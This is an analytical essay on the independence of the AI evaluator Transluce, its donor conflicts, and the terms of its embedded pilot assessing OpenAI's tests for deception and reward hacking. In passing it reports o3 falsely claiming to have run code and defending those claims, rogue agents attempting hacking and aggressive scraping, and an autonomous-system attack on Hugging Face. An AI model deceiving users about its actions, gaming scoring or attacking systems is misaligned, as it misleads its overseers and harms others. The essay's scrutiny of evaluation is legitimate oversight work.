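Recusal cannot solve this problem because everyone at Transluce is paid from the same budget, so no colleague without the conflict could take over the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for managing evaluators' financial conflicts, and both work well when one employee owns shares. At Transluce, disclosure can still help readers judge a report, but it does not reduce the pressure on the people writing it.

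Transluce could draw on its policy to answer concerns about gifts from AI developers' employees. The 2025 gifts were unrestricted and came from individuals, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can use them to control Transluce's work. The employees may also disagree about what good scrutiny of their employer looks like.

Refusing AI developers' money would not remove every tie to them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, despite its strict rules on money. Gyges's evidence includes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them.

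The reply is convincing about control, since nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic can direct Transluce's work through its employees' donations. It is less convincing about dependence, because losing 32 percent of its revenue would hurt Transluce whatever the donors' reasons for leaving. Anthropic's employees also gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's, so the pressures would not cancel out in a report comparing the two companies' models.

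The number of donors also matters. Transluce could publish that number for each company, along with the share of revenue from the largest gift, without naming any donors.

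## The OpenAI assessment as a test of the rules

On 13 November 2026, Transluce announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, the first public case in which Transluce's rules will apply to work in a developer's own offices. Its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Evaluators call this arrangement an embedded assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as the start date, so the work should end around mid-January 2027. As of 5 December, neither organization appears to have confirmed that the pilot had begun.

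OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Transluce; METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; and Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings.

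### What Transluce can see

Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's tests, not certify its models. If one of those tests finds little deception, for example, Transluce can look for deception that the test missed.

For the assessment, Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. It can read their raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. It can also see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Transluce may also run some of its own tools and tests on the models.

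Outside evaluators have rarely had most of this material, but Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI chooses the models and evaluations, and Transluce has to ask for anything else. An OpenAI researcher could presumably look at related experiments or ask a colleague why a test had changed.

Access to staff is an important gap. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce's published terms do not mention interviews. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

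The pilot is also short. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has not said how many people it will send. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce will see OpenAI's tests only as they are during the pilot, and they may change soon after Transluce's staff leave.

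### Who decides

OpenAI will not pay Transluce or its staff for the pilot, but it will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Transluce must therefore pay its staff from its own budget, which in 2025 included donations from OpenAI employees. Working on OpenAI's devices should help protect the company's secrets, but it may also let OpenAI see which records the evaluators open.

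OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use them to exclude a critic. Transluce promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but made no such promise about rejected staff.

OpenAI also decides whether to approve requests for more access. Its control over the scope could affect the findings even if it never edits the report. If OpenAI supplied five good evaluations and left out a poor one, Transluce might accurately report that the five were good, and readers might think better of OpenAI's testing than they should.

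Transluce writes the report and has editorial control, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The published terms do not specify who decides if Transluce disagrees with a requested redaction. Transluce warned that redactions could limit the evidence it can share, which suggests that it cannot ignore them. Apollo Research has published a term of its own agreement that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction only because a finding is unfavorable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce's agreement may have a similar clause, but its announcement does not mention one.

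It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI releases an internal-only model after the pilot. Transluce might then be free to publish its results, or it might have to test the public version again.

### What the safeguards can do

Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI more reason to grant reasonable requests, since any refusal would be made public. But Transluce can only request material it knows about, which is one reason interviews matter. An employee might mention an abandoned test that isn't in the documents OpenAI supplied.

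Transluce can also tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. That would stop OpenAI from presenting a heavily redacted report as a complete one. Readers would know that evidence was missing, but not whether it was a minor technical detail or the main reason for concern.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay model releases over safety concerns, so a serious finding could have consequences even if the public never saw it.

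The same committee hears disputes. Transluce must first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly. Transluce can therefore bypass a hostile manager, but not OpenAI as a whole. Transluce itself classes the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer. The published terms provide no outside arbitrator, and no regulator is due to receive the unredacted report.

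### The pilot under Transluce's own policy

The published terms do not break Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy's ban on editorial control applies only to money, but OpenAI is supplying computing and access. If OpenAI had paid cash under the same agreement, Transluce would have had to consider whether the redaction right amounted to editorial control.

Transluce has already disclosed the free computing and must disclose it again in the report, along with the donations it received from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI could cite the larger donations from Anthropic employees to dispute findings it disliked, and a skeptical reader could cite the donations from OpenAI employees to question favorable ones.

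Outsiders can't yet check whether Transluce will follow its recusal rule. Transluce has not named the members of the embedded team or the people who will supervise them, or said whether any of them reported a conflict.

### The pilot under the September open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, less than two months before Transluce announced the pilot. The signatories set out five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluations. The table divides those conditions into separate demands and compares each one with what Transluce has published.

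| Demand in the letter | The OpenAI pilot | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not own or govern the evaluator | OpenAI has no such control over Transluce | Yes |
| No payment or reward depends on the findings | No payment, and no sign of another reward tied to findings | Yes, as far as the terms show |
| No other significant business with the company | No revenue from OpenAI in 2025; figures for 2026 are not public | Unclear |
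| Full editorial control | Transluce writes the report but cannot publish everything it finds | No |
| Several evaluators covering a range of risks | Four organizations, focused on alignment and safeguards | Partly |
| Openness about methods, access and terms | A public summary of the terms, with more promised in the report | Mostly |
| Redactions only for critical interests, within a time limit | Redactions can cover non-public information in general; no published time limit | No on scope, unclear on timing |
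| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | A direct route to a board committee if other steps fail | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits | Not mentioned in the announcement | Unclear |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records | No |

The signatories accept redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Almost everything Transluce sees at OpenAI will be non-public, including some material that would embarrass the company without endangering anyone. The broader wording on redactions might allow OpenAI to ask Transluce to remove such material.

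Steinhardt, Schwettmann and Stosz signed the letter, but their lab then accepted terms that fall short of the letter's conditions. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because several of those conditions are demands on AI companies, and an evaluator cannot grant itself better access. If Transluce had refused the terms, it would have learned less about OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI might have chosen a less demanding evaluator.

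Weak terms could become normal. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The letter is not a formal standard, but it gave OpenAI a detailed list of minimum conditions two months earlier. If other developers copy the pilot, they can point out that a founding member of the Forum accepted its terms.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilot program because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to host them. He also wrote that it does not meet Altman's pledge and worried that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge. Transluce has stated publicly that it lacks employee-like access, which makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the pilot fulfills the pledge.

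### Why a publication limit binds an unpaid evaluator

A contract doesn't need a cash payment to be enforceable. OpenAI gives Transluce access it could not otherwise get, and in return Transluce accepts limits on what it may publish. If Transluce broke those limits, OpenAI could end the access and might be able to sue.

Suppose OpenAI's tests suggest that an internal-only model deceives users in 1 percent of conversations, but Transluce finds deception in 10 percent. Transluce could give that result to the Safety and Security Committee but could not publish it. The same would be true if Transluce had no donors at OpenAI and had paid for its own computing.

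The ban may matter less in this pilot than in others because Transluce is studying OpenAI's tests. A test that misses deception in an internal-only model may also miss it in a released one. Transluce could publish the result for the released model, so the public would still learn that the test was faulty.

This would not work for a behavior that appeared only in the newer model. That is a serious limitation, because GovAI argues for embedded assessments on the grounds that many risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. A developer may give an unreleased model access to the company's code or use it for AI research long before customers can use it. Transluce can examine at least one such model, but the public will not see the results.

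The prospect of future access can also influence an evaluator with a legal right to publish. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent this. In his fictional example, an evaluator worries that the company will not invite him back unless his report is glowing. Transluce has a similar incentive, because it hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 and OpenAI will have read its first report by then.

Transluce also has a reason to be tough, because donors, governments and the public will have little use for its work if they think it protects the companies it evaluates. OpenAI, in turn, gains little credibility from an evaluator that nobody believes. These incentives may keep Transluce honest, but they do not give it a right to conduct another assessment.

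Bak-Coleman also compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, who work for a government regulator. Federal rules require plants to give these inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, so a plant operator cannot end their visits because it disliked an earlier report. Transluce's access, by contrast, comes from an agreement with the company it is examining.

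### Work that needs less permission

Transluce has previously published criticism of OpenAI after receiving early access to a model. In April 2025, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. It found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and defended these claims when challenged. Transluce published the findings on 16 April, the day OpenAI released the model.

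Transluce needed OpenAI's cooperation to test o3 before its release, but afterward anyone with access to the model could look for the same behavior. This made the findings easier to check and would have made them hard to suppress for long. Outsiders will not be able to repeat much of the new assessment because they will lack the internal tests, transcripts or unreleased models.

Transluce did not permanently lose access after criticizing o3, as OpenAI agreed to the pilot 19 months later. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and a company may tolerate criticism of a flaw that customers could have found themselves more easily than a critical report on its internal safety work.

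Transluce's investigations of AI agents on the public internet depend much less on developers. On 23 September 2026, it reported rogue agent activity and attempted hacking it had found on urlquery.net, a service that scans websites. A week later, it reported that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. The evidence was already outside developers' control, so Transluce did not need to send a draft to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic for redaction.

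The disadvantage of public traces is that they often don't show who is responsible. In October, Transluce published three posts by volunteers. One named the models involved, which included Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's xAI. The other two covered searches of historical newspapers and an attempt to answer a benchmark question with code spread across 42 web addresses. In both cases, the model and its operator were unknown.

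A developer could check its logs to see whether its agents were involved, and an embedded evaluator might be able to do the same. But the developer might then control whether the public learned the answer. Transluce plans to continue its public research and incident investigations alongside embedded work, so it would still have something to publish about AI companies if they stopped giving it access.

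### The plan for 2027

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Since the pilot should end in mid-January, they may have to negotiate the new terms while Transluce is still writing its report or OpenAI is reviewing it. That would give OpenAI leverage just when Transluce has to decide how hard to contest redactions.

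Transluce expects the pilot to lead to a larger program that embeds its staff at AI developers. It has not named other hosts, but the signatories of the September letter cited public statements by Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as encouraging signs that companies would embed evaluators.

Expansion would create a funding problem, because Transluce would have to either cover the salaries of several embedded teams with donations or take income from the companies it examined. The letter would allow a fee that did not depend on the findings, but if Transluce followed the letter's limit on other business, it would lose each new host as a potential customer for its software.

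Anthropic would be the hardest test of the rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organizations but named only Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce relies on donations from Anthropic's employees but would still meet that condition, and neither its own policy nor the September letter would stop it from embedding staff at Anthropic.
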